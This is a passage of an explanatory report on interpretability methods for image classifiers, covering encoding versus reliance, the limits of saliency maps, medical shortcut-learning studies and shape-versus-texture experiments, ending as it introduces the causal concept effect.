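# Model-centric approaches to finding which high-level properties drive a machine learning model's decisions

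## What does it mean for a model to decide by a high-level property?

An image classifier is a program that labels pictures, for example as "dog" or "pneumonia". Most classifiers today are neural networks, which are chains of simple arithmetic whose numerical settings are learned from examples. Nobody specifies which aspects of a picture should count towards which label, so a classifier can give correct answers for reasons its makers never intended. Researchers in explainable artificial intelligence, the field that studies why models produce the outputs they do, have built many tools for finding those reasons. The best known is the saliency map, usually a heatmap laid over the input, which scores each part of the input by how much it affects the output. A saliency map may highlight a dog's head without showing whether the shape of the head, the texture of the fur or the colour produced the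 label. Model-centric approaches try to find out by starting from the internal workings of the trained model.

### Inside a trained classifier

A classifier receives a picture as a list of numbers, one or more for each pixel, and processes them with basic units called neurons. *Sparks of Explainability* (Fel, 2024), a doctoral thesis on explaining vision models, defines a neuron as the function σ(w·x + b). The neuron multiplies each number in x by a weight in w, adds up the products and a constant b called the bias, and applies a fixed non-linear function σ to the total. A common choice of σ turns negative totals into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged.

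A layer is a set of neurons that sit side by side, and a network stacks layers so that the outputs of one become the inputs of the next. The numbers a layer produces for a picture are its activations. Layers between the input and the output are called hidden layers. The last layer gives a score for each label, and the label with the highest score is the network's decision.

Training sets the network's weights and biases, together called the parameters. It requires labelled pictures and a loss function, which measures how far the network's output is from the correct label. The usual algorithm, stochastic gradient descent, takes a small batch of pictures and computes the gradient of the loss, a list of how fast the loss would rise if each parameter increased slightly. It then moves every parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats the process with many more batches.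 The same calculus gives the gradient of an output score with respect to each pixel or each activation in a hidden layer, and many explanation methods depend on these two gradients.

Training can lead a model to rely on any regularity in the training pictures that lowers the loss, whether or not a person would accept it as a reason for the label. Reading the parameters afterwards does little to show which regularities the model uses, because there are too many parameters. Fel gives figures of 25 million for ResNet50, a widely used image network, and 632 million for a large vision transformer.

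### Pixels and dogs' heads

*Semantic Match* (Cinà, Röber and colleagues, 2023), a paper on explanation methods for healthcare, calls a single entry of a classifier's input a low-level feature and a pattern over a group of entries a high-level feature. In a photograph, the low-level features are pixel values. A group of pixels with the shape and colour of a dog's head is a high-level feature, and it has a meaning that no single pixel value has.

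In a table of patient records, by contrast, a single entry can be meaningful on its own. A clinician understands a systolic blood pressure of 180 without looking at any other column. Records also contain high-level patterns. Cinà and colleagues mention a patient type that has no column of its own but follows from a combination of glucose, body mass index and other values. Failing kidneys would be a similar case, since they show up as a joint pattern in blood values such as creatinine, urea and potassium. Text falls in between, because some words are clear on their own and others depend heavily on context.

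A high-level property, such as "has stripes", "is furry" or "shows an enlarged heart", is a pattern that people can name and that spans many low-level features. Much of the literature calls such a property a concept. Explaining a decision by these properties is difficult because one group of pixels has many of them at once. The pixels of a dog's head have an outline, a texture, a colour and a position in the frame, and a classifier could respond to any of these or to a mixture.

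### A model with two pixels

A very small network makes the matter exact. Take a picture with two pixels, p1 and p2, where 0 is black and larger numbers are lighter. Both pixels feed a hidden layer with two neurons, which have no bias and no non-linear function:

h = (p1 + p2, p1 − p2)

The first entry of h is the picture's brightness, and the second is its contrast, which is positive when the left pixel is lighter. Each is a simple example of a high-level property because it depends on both pixels together. Suppose two models share this hidden layer, but Model A outputs the first entry and Model B outputs the second.

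| Input (p1, p2) | Brightness | Contrast | Output of A | Output of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| (2, 1) | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |

The two models give the same output at (1, 0) and on every other picture whose right-hand pixel is black, so someone who tested them only on such pictures would think they were the same model. At (1, 1), A gives 2 and B gives 0.

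Both models have the same hidden layer, which encodes brightness and contrast, so both properties can be read off from either model. But the last two rows of the table show that Model A relies on brightness and Model B on contrast. Going from (1, 0) to (2, 1) raises the brightness from 1 to 3 and leaves the contrast at 1, and only A's output changes. Going from (1, 0) to (0, 1) reverses the contrast and leaves the brightness at 1, and only B's output changes.

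A model encodes a property if the property can be read from the model's internal states, whether or not the model uses it. A model relies on a property if changing that property alone would change the output. A model decides by a high-level property if it relies on that property. The word "alone" matters because, for example, the step from (1, 0) to (1, 1) separates the two models but changes brightness and contrast together, so it can't show which property was responsible in either model.

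### Encoding without reliance

Real networks are much harder to read than this one, and researchers have often taken encoding as a sign of reliance. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026), a review across philosophy, neuroscience and computer science, separates four things that people may mean when they say an internal state represents something: the state carries information about it, the information is useful for the task, the information is in a format that later stages can use, and later stages actually use it. The first three can hold without the fourth, so encoding a property does not show that the network relies on it. The review illustrates the question of format with the eye. The signal leaving the retina contains the information about which object is in view, but the brain has to process it much further before a simple readout could recover the object. Whether a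 state encodes a property therefore depends partly on how powerful a readout one allows. Researchers mostly use a linear readout, which is a weighted sum of activations, and they call the small classifier they train for this purpose a probe.

Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, compared what a single network encodes with what it uses. They trained a vision transformer to count between one and ten black rectangles in synthetic images, until it made no errors. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and keeps a separate list of activations for each patch, plus one for a summary token that gathers information from the whole image. They used probes to measure how well the count could be read at each of the 12 layers. To test whether the network used the count, they copied activations from a run on one image into a run on another with a different count,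 and checked whether the output moved towards the count of the first image.

The two measurements often disagreed. By the middle layers, a probe could read the count from the summary token with over 90 percent accuracy, yet copying the token at that depth did not change the answer. In the final layers, a probe could also read the count from the patches containing objects with over 90 percent accuracy, but copying those patches did not change the answer either. In the middle layers, the same patches held the count only weakly, yet copying them could change the answer. The network's design partly explains this, because a standard vision transformer computes its output from the summary token, so patches cannot affect the output after the last exchange between tokens. The experiment also covered only one model and very simple pictures. The network clearly relies on the number of objects, but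 being able to read the count from a token does not show that the answer depends on that token's copy of it.

The same gap can apply to a whole property, and in medicine this matters in practice. Chest X-ray models encode information about a patient's sex and race, but Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, pointed out that it was unclear how to establish whether a model uses it. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, measured this for ten X-ray findings and six existing image models, four trained on everyday pictures and two on biomedical ones. They used the AUROC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Probes predicted sex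 from the activations with an AUROC of 0.942. Kim and colleagues then subtracted the part of the activations that a linear formula could predict from sex and retrained the classifier for each finding, whose AUROC fell by less than 0.001 on average. Heart failure was harder to predict from the activations, with an AUROC of 0.774, but removing it lowered AUROC by 0.018, the largest drop among 24 patient characteristics.

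These figures show that the ease of reading a property is a poor guide to how much predictions depend on it. They do not show that the models ignore sex, because the subtraction removes only linear traces, and a more flexible probe could still read sex from what remained, with an AUROC of 0.97. Kim and colleagues describe their measure as associational, not causal. A stronger conclusion requires intervening on the property and observing the result. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) recommends this as a general rule, partly because of experience in neuroscience. Experimenters can read the category of a seen object from many parts of the human visual system, but only some of those parts predict how the person will categorise it.

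### Three places to start

Suppose someone wants to know which property a given classifier relies on. There are broadly three places to begin.

A data-centred method varies or selects inputs and observes only the model's outputs, not its internals. Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *RoentMod*, built an image editor that adds a chosen disease sign to a real chest X-ray and largely preserves the rest of the patient's anatomy. They added single signs to X-rays without findings and fed the results to existing diagnostic models. Predictions rose for diseases that had not been added. In one large model, adding a lung mass raised the ranking of every other disease tested by 20 to 58 percentile points. The test comes close to the definition of reliance, although the edits did not always change only the chosen sign. When asked for fluid in the lungs, the editor also produced an enlarged heart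 in 92 percent of cases.

Explainer-centred methods start from the explanation instead. They keep an existing technique, such as the saliency map, and improve or test what it produces. In *Fixing confirmation bias in feature attribution methods via semantic match*, Cinà, Fernández-Llaneza and colleagues (2023) ask the user to state a hypothesis about the model and then test whether the explanations support it. In an example from the earlier *Semantic Match* paper, a user looks at a heatmap for a picture of a dog and supposes that it marks the tail. To check, the user collects other pictures with similar heatmaps and sees whether those heatmaps also mark tails, then collects pictures of animals with tails and sees whether they produce similar heatmaps.

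The third is the model itself. A model-centric method starts from the trained model's internal states and computations, or from how its designers built it. For example, Huang and Chang change an internal state directly by copying activations, then follow the effect to the output. In the two-pixel case, a model-centric method would find brightness and contrast in the hidden layer and trace which of them reaches the output.

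### Competing uses of "model-centric"

Researchers do not agree on what counts as "model-centric". *Provably Robust Model-Centric Explanations for Critical Decision-Making* (Morales, Gisolfi and colleagues, 2021) reserves the term for a logical analysis that translates a trained model into a formula and searches for the smallest change to the input that would alter the decision. The paper contrasts this with two popular tools, LIME and SHAP, which it calls data-centric. LIME fits a simple linear model to the classifier's behaviour around one input, and SHAP credits each feature with its average effect on the output when it is added to different combinations of other features.

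By contrast, Bhattacharya, Stumpf and Verbert (2025), in *Importance of User Control in Data-Centric Steering for Healthcare Experts*, call SHAP a model-centric explanation because it describes what influences the model's decisions. They call an explanation data-centric if it describes patterns in the training data. They also use "model-centric" for improving a model by adjusting its algorithm and settings, and "data-centric" for improving it by cleaning its data. Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, use the broader term "model-centered interpretability" for nearly every tool that helps developers analyse a model, from decision trees to experiments on single neurons, including LIME and SHAP.

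The disagreement over SHAP is understandable, because SHAP works by varying inputs but its result describes the model. The rest of this report classifies methods by where they start. SHAP and LIME are therefore explanation techniques, and work that refines or checks them is explainer-centred. Logical analysis like that of Morales and colleagues is model-centric, because it starts from the structure of the trained model. Some saliency maps are harder to place because they use gradients that pass through every layer of the network. This report counts them as explanation techniques too, since their output is still a score for each part of the input.

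### Diagnosis without the lungs

Being wrong about which property a model uses can have serious consequences. In *Mask of Truth*, Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2025) used 93,203 chest X-rays from PadChest, a public collection, and trained networks to recognise five conditions, including pneumonia and an enlarged heart. For all five conditions, networks trained on whole X-rays did better on images with the lungs blacked out than on images showing only the lungs. On lungs alone, some scores were near or below chance. Networks that never saw the lungs, because a black rectangle covered them during training and testing, still reached an AUROC of at least 0.74 for every condition.

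Part of this performance has a medical basis, because an enlarged heart remains visible when a mask follows the outline of the lungs, and fluid around the lungs may too. To test how well a doctor could read such images, Sourget and colleagues gave a sample to a radiology resident with five years of experience, who found 2 of the 35 cases of the conditions in the images without lungs. The study was small, but the networks did far better than the resident. Explanations of individual predictions pointed to pacemakers as a likely cue. Pacemakers often accompany an enlarged heart but are not part of the condition. Other explanations highlighted the edges of the image for no apparent reason. On X-rays from a different collection, the networks trained without the lungs performed close to chance.

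Looking at the region would at least have raised suspicion in that case, but the same study contains a less obvious one. Sourget and colleagues also trained networks to detect glaucoma, an eye disease, from photographs of the retina. Doctors look at the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye, and judge the size of the pale cup inside it relative to the disc; the size of the disc alone is not a sign of the disease. The masking test gave no cause for alarm, since networks scored 0.78 when trained and tested on the disc alone and 0.58 without it. SHAP also highlighted the disc, as it should. But when Sourget and colleagues enlarged the masks for only one of the two groups, healthy or diseased, the scores shifted markedly, and the disc-only network reached a perfect 1.0 at the smallest enlargement. That network may have been relying on the size of the disc rather than the relative size of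 the cup, and the heatmap would have looked the same in either case.

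## Why can a saliency map not name the property?

The heatmap in the glaucoma example could not show which property of the optic disc mattered, because a saliency map gives each part of the picture only one score, and the disc's size, colour and texture all belong to the same pixels. Critics have also found that some maps hardly depend on what the network has learned, that viewers tend to see what they expected in them, and that there is usually no known right answer to compare them with. The severity of these problems depends partly on the method that produces the map.

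### Three ways to compute a map

The simplest map is the gradient of a label's score with respect to the pixels. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, used it to highlight the areas of a picture that count towards a given label. If S(x) is the score of the label "dog" for a picture x, the map is

∂S/∂x

and its entry for a pixel is the rate at which the score would rise if that pixel became slightly lighter. Software computes all the entries in one backward pass through the network. Many displays drop the signs, so a pixel that would lower the score looks the same as one that would raise it.

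Gradient times input multiplies each entry of the gradient by the value of its pixel (x · ∂S/∂x), which tends to give a sharper map. A refinement called integrated gradients starts from a baseline picture, usually all black, and changes it in small steps into the real one. It averages the gradients along the way and multiplies the average by the difference between the two pictures. This helps when a score has levelled off, because the gradient at the real picture is then close to zero even for pixels that matter.

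Selvaraju and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, started from a hidden layer instead. Their method applies to convolutional networks, whose layers slide small filters across the picture. Each filter produces a feature map, a coarse grid of activations that are high wherever the filter's pattern occurs. Grad-CAM takes the feature maps A₁, A₂ and so on from the last convolutional layer. For each one it averages the gradient of the label's score over all grid positions, which gives a weight αₖ. It then adds up the weighted feature maps and sets negative totals to zero:

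Grad-CAM = max(0, Σₖ αₖAₖ)

The result is a small grid, which software enlarges and lays over the picture.

### The two-pixel models

The models from the previous section show what these calculations leave out. Model A outputs brightness, p1 + p2, and Model B outputs contrast, p1 − p2. The maps below are for the input (1, 0), where the left pixel is white and the right one is black.

| Method | Model A (brightness) | Model B (contrast) |
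|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (1, 1) | (1, −1) |
| Gradient without signs | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Gradient times input | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Integrated gradients from black | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |

Gradient times input gives (1, 0) for both models, so the map can't be used to tell which model uses brightness and which uses contrast. The right pixel is black, so its value is 0 and the product is 0 however the model uses that pixel. But this is the pixel the models treat differently, since lightening it raises A's output and lowers B's.

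The signed gradient does separate the two. When the models are weighted sums of only two pixels, a person can recognise brightness in (1, 1) and contrast in (1, −1). A deep network's gradient has many thousands of entries and changes from picture to picture, so nobody can recognise "texture" or "shape" in it in the same way.

If we treat each hidden neuron as a single-cell feature map, Grad-CAM's weights αₖ are (1, 0) for Model A and (0, 1) for Model B. These weights correctly identify brightness as the property A uses and contrast as the one B uses. But both activations equal 1 at this input, so the weighted sum that forms the heatmap is 1 for both models and doesn't show which hidden neuron mattered.

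### One heatmap for a husky and a flute

The location objection is that a saliency map shows where a model is sensitive, but not which property there matters. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, illustrates this with two maps from one network for the same photograph of a dog. One shows the evidence for the label "Siberian husky" and the other for "transverse flute", yet they look nearly the same. Rudin adds that researchers usually show only the map for the correct label, so readers rarely see this similarity.

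One photograph can't show how often this happens, and some methods do better. Selvaraju and colleagues designed *Grad-CAM* to give different maps for different labels. But even if the flute map had highlighted another part of the picture, the husky map would still not have shown which property of the dog influenced the model's decision.

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, argued that current methods are unlikely to deliver trust, transparency or less bias in decisions about individual patients. For example, a heatmap of a chest X-ray can show a bright patch over the lower lung whether the network responds to the clouding caused by pneumonia, the border of the heart, or image grain from the scanner, and only the clouding would justify the diagnosis.

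Physicians had the same difficulty with a network that infers a patient's sex from an electrocardiogram, a recording of the heart's electrical activity. *Usefulness of Heat Map Explanations for Deep-Learning-Based Electrocardiogram Analysis* reports that they could not name any clinically meaningful waveform to which the network consistently reacted. This case was hard because doctors themselves do not know how to tell sex from these recordings. The recordings also lasted ten seconds, which may have spread the highlighting over many heartbeats.

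Some properties have no location in an image. *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues, 2020) points out that colour and contrast can affect a classification, but a map cannot pin them to individual pixels because they are general properties of the image. If a network relies on the overall brightness of a photograph, a map has to highlight the whole photograph or a misleading part of it.

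The best counterargument is that knowing the location is often enough. A pacemaker occupies its own area of an X-ray, so a heatmap that highlights that area gives a good reason to investigate. Rudin accepts that saliency maps can help show which parts of an image a classifier does not use. In a user study by Selvaraju and colleagues, Grad-CAM helped untrained people tell a stronger network from a weaker one.

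A more recent reply is to make maps for narrower questions. Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Saliency Maps*, distinguish "Why husky?" from "Why husky and not shih-tzu?" and from "Why dog?". Fur texture might matter for telling the two breeds apart but not for telling a dog from a cat, so comparing several maps could narrow down the candidate properties. They tested ten methods by blacking out the highest-scoring pixels, from 10 to 90 percent of the picture, and measuring how the label probabilities changed. On questions that contrast two labels, using ImageNet photographs and a ResNet50 network, the newest method scored 25.1, Grad-CAM 22.6 and integrated gradients 13.5.

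Newer maps are therefore better at finding the regions that separate two labels. They still don't identify the property. Even if they did, this test could not show it, because blacking out a patch of fur removes its texture, colour and outline together.

### Maps of networks with random weights

The faithfulness objection is that a map may hardly depend on what the model has learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) first tested this by erasing what a trained network had learned. They replaced its weights with random numbers in steps, from the layer nearest the output back toward the input. After each step they recomputed the maps and measured their similarity to the originals. Inception v3, a network trained on ImageNet, took 17 steps to randomize.

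The second test used a new network, trained on pictures with shuffled labels until it got more than 95 percent of those labels right. The network had memorised its examples and performed at chance on new ones. It had learned nothing about how the pictures relate to their true labels, so its maps should differ from those of a network trained on the true labels.

Plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM passed both tests, but guided backpropagation failed. This variant of the gradient map discards negative values on the way back through the network, which makes the images crisper. Its maps stayed almost unchanged as the weights became random. In the second test they changed, but they still marked most of a handwritten digit as relevant. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies Grad-CAM by guided backpropagation to add detail, also failed.

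With gradient times input and integrated gradients, the outline of a bird remained visible after Adebayo and colleagues had randomised many layers. When they took the signs into account, however, the rank correlation with the original map dropped to zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers. The outline remained because a picture multiplied by random numbers still looks roughly like the picture. The two-pixel case is an extreme version, since going from Model A to Model B replaces the output weights completely but leaves the product at (1, 0).

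Adebayo and colleagues also ran an edge detector, which marks sharp transitions in an image without using a trained model. Its output looked strikingly similar to some of the saliency maps. They explained the similarity for a network with one convolutional layer. The gradient at a pixel depends on which nearby neurons are active, and that pattern is uniform in flat areas and changes at edges.

### Two replies about faithfulness

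*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Yona and Greenfeld, 2021) argues that these results partly reflect the test images. When an image shows a handwritten digit on an empty background, the digit is the only thing a map could sensibly mark. If a random network's map marks the digit too, it matches the trained network's map because both are right, so the match is little evidence about the method. ImageNet photographs, which mostly show one centred object, may have a similar effect.

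Yona and Greenfeld therefore built tasks in which a trained and an untrained network should produce different maps. In one, each image combined two photographs, for example an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. The maps covered both halves before networks were trained on this task, but afterwards both the plain gradient and guided backpropagation marked only the espresso. So guided backpropagation can respond to what a network has learned, at least when the task forces the network to ignore something conspicuous. Yona and Greenfeld show this with example maps. They agree that nobody should use a map that is independent of the model, but think the test may be too weak to choose between methods.

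*Saliency Cards* (Boggust, Suresh and colleagues, 2023) questions the goal of complete faithfulness. A completely faithful account of a network would be something like a printout of its weights, which nobody could use. Any readable map has to leave out information, and different users can do without different things. The paper proposes a short standard document for each method that covers ten attributes, such as whether the method gives the same map when run twice, how much it depends on settings, and how it responds to changes in the model.

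One of their examples shows that the loss can be dangerous. Black pixels on an X-ray can be the sign of a fracture, but integrated gradients with the usual black baseline gives them no importance because they do not differ from the baseline. The same thing happens to the black right-hand pixel in the two-pixel example. The argument for choosing a method by its purpose is reasonable, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know the property, since every method that ends in a score per pixel leaves the property out.

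### Watermarks on cats and dogs

Newer evidence strengthens the faithfulness objection. In a well-known 2019 case, a heatmap for a network that told horses from cars highlighted a photographer's watermark, and researchers took this as proof that such maps reveal when a network relies on irrelevant features. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) asked whether the map would have highlighted the watermark even if the network had not relied on it.

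They trained networks on photographs of 4,800 cats and 4,800 dogs. For the first group of networks, 80 percent of the dogs and 20 percent of the cats had a translucent watermark, so the watermark was a useful clue. For the second group, half of the dogs and half of the cats had it, and for the third group, none did. The first group learned the shortcut. Its AUROC was 0.92 on pictures with the same watermark pattern and fell to 0.79 when cats and dogs had watermarks equally often.

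Clark and colleagues then compared the importance that five methods assigned to the watermarked area with the average for the whole image. In all three groups of networks, the ratio was about 2 when the watermark was present and about 1 when it was absent. The watermark's presence explained 45 to 67 percent of the variation, depending on the method. Whether a network had learned to treat the watermark as a clue or as irrelevant explained 2 or 3 percent.

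In a second experiment, Clark and colleagues tested lightness, a property without a location. They changed the lightness of entire photographs of animals and vehicles, and coded each picture by hue, lightness and saturation so that a map could give lightness its own share of the importance. Networks for which lightness was a clue relied on it heavily, and their AUROC dropped from 0.97 to 0.64 when it stopped being informative. But for four of the five methods, the share given to lightness varied with how light the test picture was, and differed little between networks that had a reason to use lightness and those that did not.

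Part of the watermark's importance may be genuine, however, because a watermark can disturb a network that has never seen one. The third group's AUROC fell from 0.90 to 0.87 when half the pictures had watermarks. Clark and colleagues also discarded the signs of the importance scores, although the signs had changed most in the earlier randomisation tests. They did not test the plain gradient or Grad-CAM, the two methods that had passed those tests.

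In another check, which is harder to dismiss, they repeated the watermark experiment with the number code reversed, so that 0 stood for the brightest value and 1 for the darkest. The pictures stayed the same and the networks were about as accurate as before. But this arbitrary change in how colours were stored reversed the explanations from two of the five methods, which now gave the watermarked area less importance than the same area without a watermark. Integrated gradients did the same for two of the three groups of networks.

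### A mathematical limit

Experiments like these cover particular networks and methods. *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) proves a general result about methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output for the input and its output for a baseline. It is linear if, whenever one model is a weighted sum of others, its scores for that model are the same weighted sum of its scores for the others. SHAP and integrated gradients are both complete and linear. The theorem also assumes a moderately rich class of possible models, a condition that neural networks easily satisfy.

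The problem arises even in a picture with one pixel, whose brightness p runs from 0 (black) to 1 (white). Let Model C output p. Let Model D's output rise from 0 at black to 2 at mid-grey, then fall to 1 at white. If the pixel is white and the baseline is black, both outputs increase by 1 from the baseline. Completeness requires the scores to add up to that change, so the only pixel gets a score of 1 in both models. But if the pixel gets slightly darker, C's output falls and D's output rises. The score reflects the total change from the baseline, not how the model behaves near the actual input. Linearity helps extend this to many pixels, since a complicated model can be a sum of simple ones.

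A rule that uses the scores to answer such questions about a model's behaviour near an input may do no better than random guessing. We therefore cannot generally infer from a SHAP or integrated-gradients map whether changing a pixel would change the output, and so whether the model relies on that pixel. This problem arises even for a single low-level feature, before we consider high-level properties.

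The theorem concerns what saliency maps can guarantee and doesn't show that every map misleads. In practice, a network may behave smoothly enough for the scores to be a fair guide. The theorem also doesn't cover methods that are not complete, such as the plain gradient, which by definition correctly describes the effect of very small changes to a pixel. For larger changes, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and then running the model repeatedly on altered inputs. In the one-pixel case, running the model once with a slightly darker pixel would answer the question.

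### Reading in the expected property

The confirmation objection is that viewers read into a saliency map the property they expected to find. If a heatmap highlights a cat's ears, for example, it is natural to conclude that the network recognises cats by their ears. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, use this example to show how strongly maps appeal to intuition, and they compare looking at visualisations to a Rorschach test, in which people describe what they see in an inkblot. Edges make the problem worse because they attract the human eye and also dominate many gradient maps, so a map can look sensible whether or not it reflects the model. In medicine, *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* warns of an "illusion of interpretability" when a heatmap happens to agree with a clinician's intuition.

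Alqaraawi and colleagues tested whether saliency maps help people predict what a network will recognise. They showed 64 participants with technical backgrounds 12 example pictures at a time, each with the network's labels, and asked whether the network would recognise a cat or a horse in a new picture. Half the participants also saw a saliency map for each example. Participants with maps were right 60.7 percent of the time and those without 55.1 percent, a difference that only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.045), and those with maps were no more confident in their answers.

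The maps had a much larger effect on what people noticed. Participants also listed the features they thought the network was sensitive to. With maps, 83.9 percent of the listed features were ones a map could highlight, such as ears, legs or fur, compared with 54.6 percent without maps. People without maps mentioned colour and background more often. Alqaraawi and colleagues suggest that maps may lead viewers to neglect properties that have no location, although their data were not enough to establish this.

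The study is good evidence that saliency maps direct attention, but weaker evidence that they confirm mistaken beliefs. Nobody knew which features the network used, so nobody could check whether the lists were correct. The study also covered only one network, one mapping method and two kinds of animal. Defenders of saliency maps can point to the small improvement in prediction and argue that a viewer's guess is harmless if treated as a hypothesis to test, as in the semantic match procedure of Cinà and colleagues.

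### No answer key

The testability objection is that such a guess is hard to check, because the right explanation is usually unknown. A photograph may come with the label "husky", but not with a record of which property the network used to choose that label. Yona and Greenfeld note that this makes it hard even to measure whether one saliency method improves on another.

Because the correct answer is unknown, researchers judge saliency maps by indirect measures, such as how much a label's score drops when they cover the highlighted pixels. These measures often disagree, and Boggust and colleagues report that methods commonly pass some tests of faithfulness and fail others. In a 2026 comparison by Elisha and colleagues, the method that came first on all four of their new measures came only third on an older one. They took this as a sign that the older measure was flawed, partly because the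 method's maps looked well focused. They may be right, but without a known answer, the same results could equally be evidence against the method or the new measures.

Researchers can design a task so that they know what the network must use, as Yona and Greenfeld did with the espresso and Clark and colleagues with the watermark. If a network can succeed only by looking at the espresso, a correct map should highlight it. But these tasks are artificial, and a method that works on them may still fail on a hospital's X-rays, where several real properties overlap in the same place.

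Leavitt and Morcos ask instead for hypotheses that could turn out false. The claim that a network looks at the ears is hard to refute with a heatmap. Anyone with the network can test the more specific claim that it relies on the ears' pointed shape, because rounding the ears without changing the fur or colour should then lower the score for "cat".

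## How far do methods that start from the data or the explainer get?

One data-centred test is to round a cat's ears in an image and see how the model's score for "cat" changes. Such tests work even without access to the model's internals. Researchers have used them to study the well-known question of whether image classifiers recognise objects by shape or by texture.

### Cats with elephant skin

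*ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) compared two accounts of how convolutional networks recognise objects. In one, a network combines edges into parts and parts into whole shapes. In the other, it needs only patches of texture, such as fur, feathers or metal. The networks did much worse than people on silhouettes and line drawings, which have shape but little texture. But these pictures also look very different from the training photographs, and that difference alone might explain the errors.

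Geirhos and colleagues therefore made natural-looking pictures in which shape and texture conflict. They used style transfer, which repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another, to give a cat the skin of an elephant. A ResNet50 network gave "tabby cat" a probability of 71 percent for the original photograph. For the repainted one, it gave "Indian elephant" 64 percent, and its top three labels included no kind of cat.

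They made 1,280 of these pictures from 16 everyday categories and showed them to four networks, and to people for 0.3 seconds each. If nₛ is the number of answers that match the shape and nₜ the number that match the texture, then

shape bias = nₛ / (nₛ + nₜ)

People had a shape bias of 95.9 percent, compared with 22.1 percent for ResNet50 and 42.9 percent for the most shape-biased of the four networks. The formula excludes answers that match neither property, and there were many of these because many of the pictures were hard for both people and networks.

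Training mattered more than the network's design. Geirhos and colleagues repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer predicted the label. The same type of network had a shape bias of 81 percent when trained on these pictures.

### Removing one cue at a time

Seven years later, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, found three faults in this experiment. The borrowed textures also carried colours and bits of outline, so a network could answer "elephant" without relying on texture. Style transfer covered the background as well as the object, so texture filled more of the picture than shape did. People answered by clicking on icons that showed the outlines of the 16 categories, which may have nudged them towards shape. Burgert and colleagues also object to the forced choice,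 because when two cues conflict, a network may follow the more conspicuous one even if it depends more on the other in ordinary photographs.

Instead, they weakened one property at a time in 800 photographs from 16 categories. To disrupt the overall shape, they cut each picture into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffled the tiles. A 6 by 6 grid also broke up local shape, such as the outline of a wheel or an ear. They reduced texture with a bilateral filter, which smooths surfaces but keeps strong edges, and removed colour by converting the pictures to greyscale. The table shows accuracy on the altered pictures as a percentage of accuracy on the originals. CLIP is a model trained to match pictures with captions.

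| | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97 | 76 | 98 | 100 |
| ResNet50, basic training | 83 | 28 | 80 | 92 |
| ResNet50, modern training | 94 | 62 | 87 | 95 |
| CLIP vision transformer | 96 | 76 | 95 | 98 |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape, and that better training reduces this reliance a good deal.

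The comparison between the columns is less reliable than it looks, because the alterations were not equally strong. Burgert and colleagues measured their strength on scales where an unaltered picture scores 1. The bilateral filter left texture at 0.52, while the finer shuffling left shape at 0.18. The scales measure different things, so the two figures are not strictly comparable, but texture might have mattered more if the filter had removed more of it. Shuffling also creates artificial edges between tiles, which may cause errors unrelated to the loss of shape. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge both problems and say that no filter can completely remove one property while leaving the others unchanged.

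The two-pixel models show that this can be impossible even in principle. The picture (1, 0) has brightness 1 and contrast 1. Setting both pixels to 0.5 removes the contrast and keeps the brightness, and Model A's output stays at 1 while Model B's falls to 0. Removing the brightness and keeping the contrast would require the pixels to be (0.5, −0.5), but pixel values cannot be negative.

The two experiments may not contradict each other. *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* (2026) points out that conflicting cues show which one a network follows when they disagree, not how much ordinary recognition depends on each. Suppose a network can recognise most cats from either shape or texture, but gives texture more weight. It will call the repainted cat an elephant, yet lose little accuracy when a filter blurs the fur, because the shape is still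 there. Burgert and colleagues partly checked for such overlap by suppressing two properties together. Networks did best when only shape remained, worse with only texture, and very badly with only colour.

Doubts about the older images remain in any case. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) shows examples of repainted images whose intended shape or texture is unclear.

Which features networks rely on also depends on the kind of image. When Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet50 networks on five collections of medical images, removing colour substantially reduced performance on four. The fifth consisted of chest X-rays, which have no colour. Removing texture reduced performance more for networks trained on aerial and satellite images than for the others, perhaps because fields and housing estates look like textures from above. So the claim that networks rely on shape holds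 at best for everyday photographs.

### The effect of a single concept

Shape and texture are very broad properties. To ask about a narrower one, such as the presence of a car, Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, borrowed a definition from the study of cause and effect. The causal effect of a concept C on a classifier f is

CaCE = E[f(I) | do(C = 1)] − E[f(I) | do(C = 0)]

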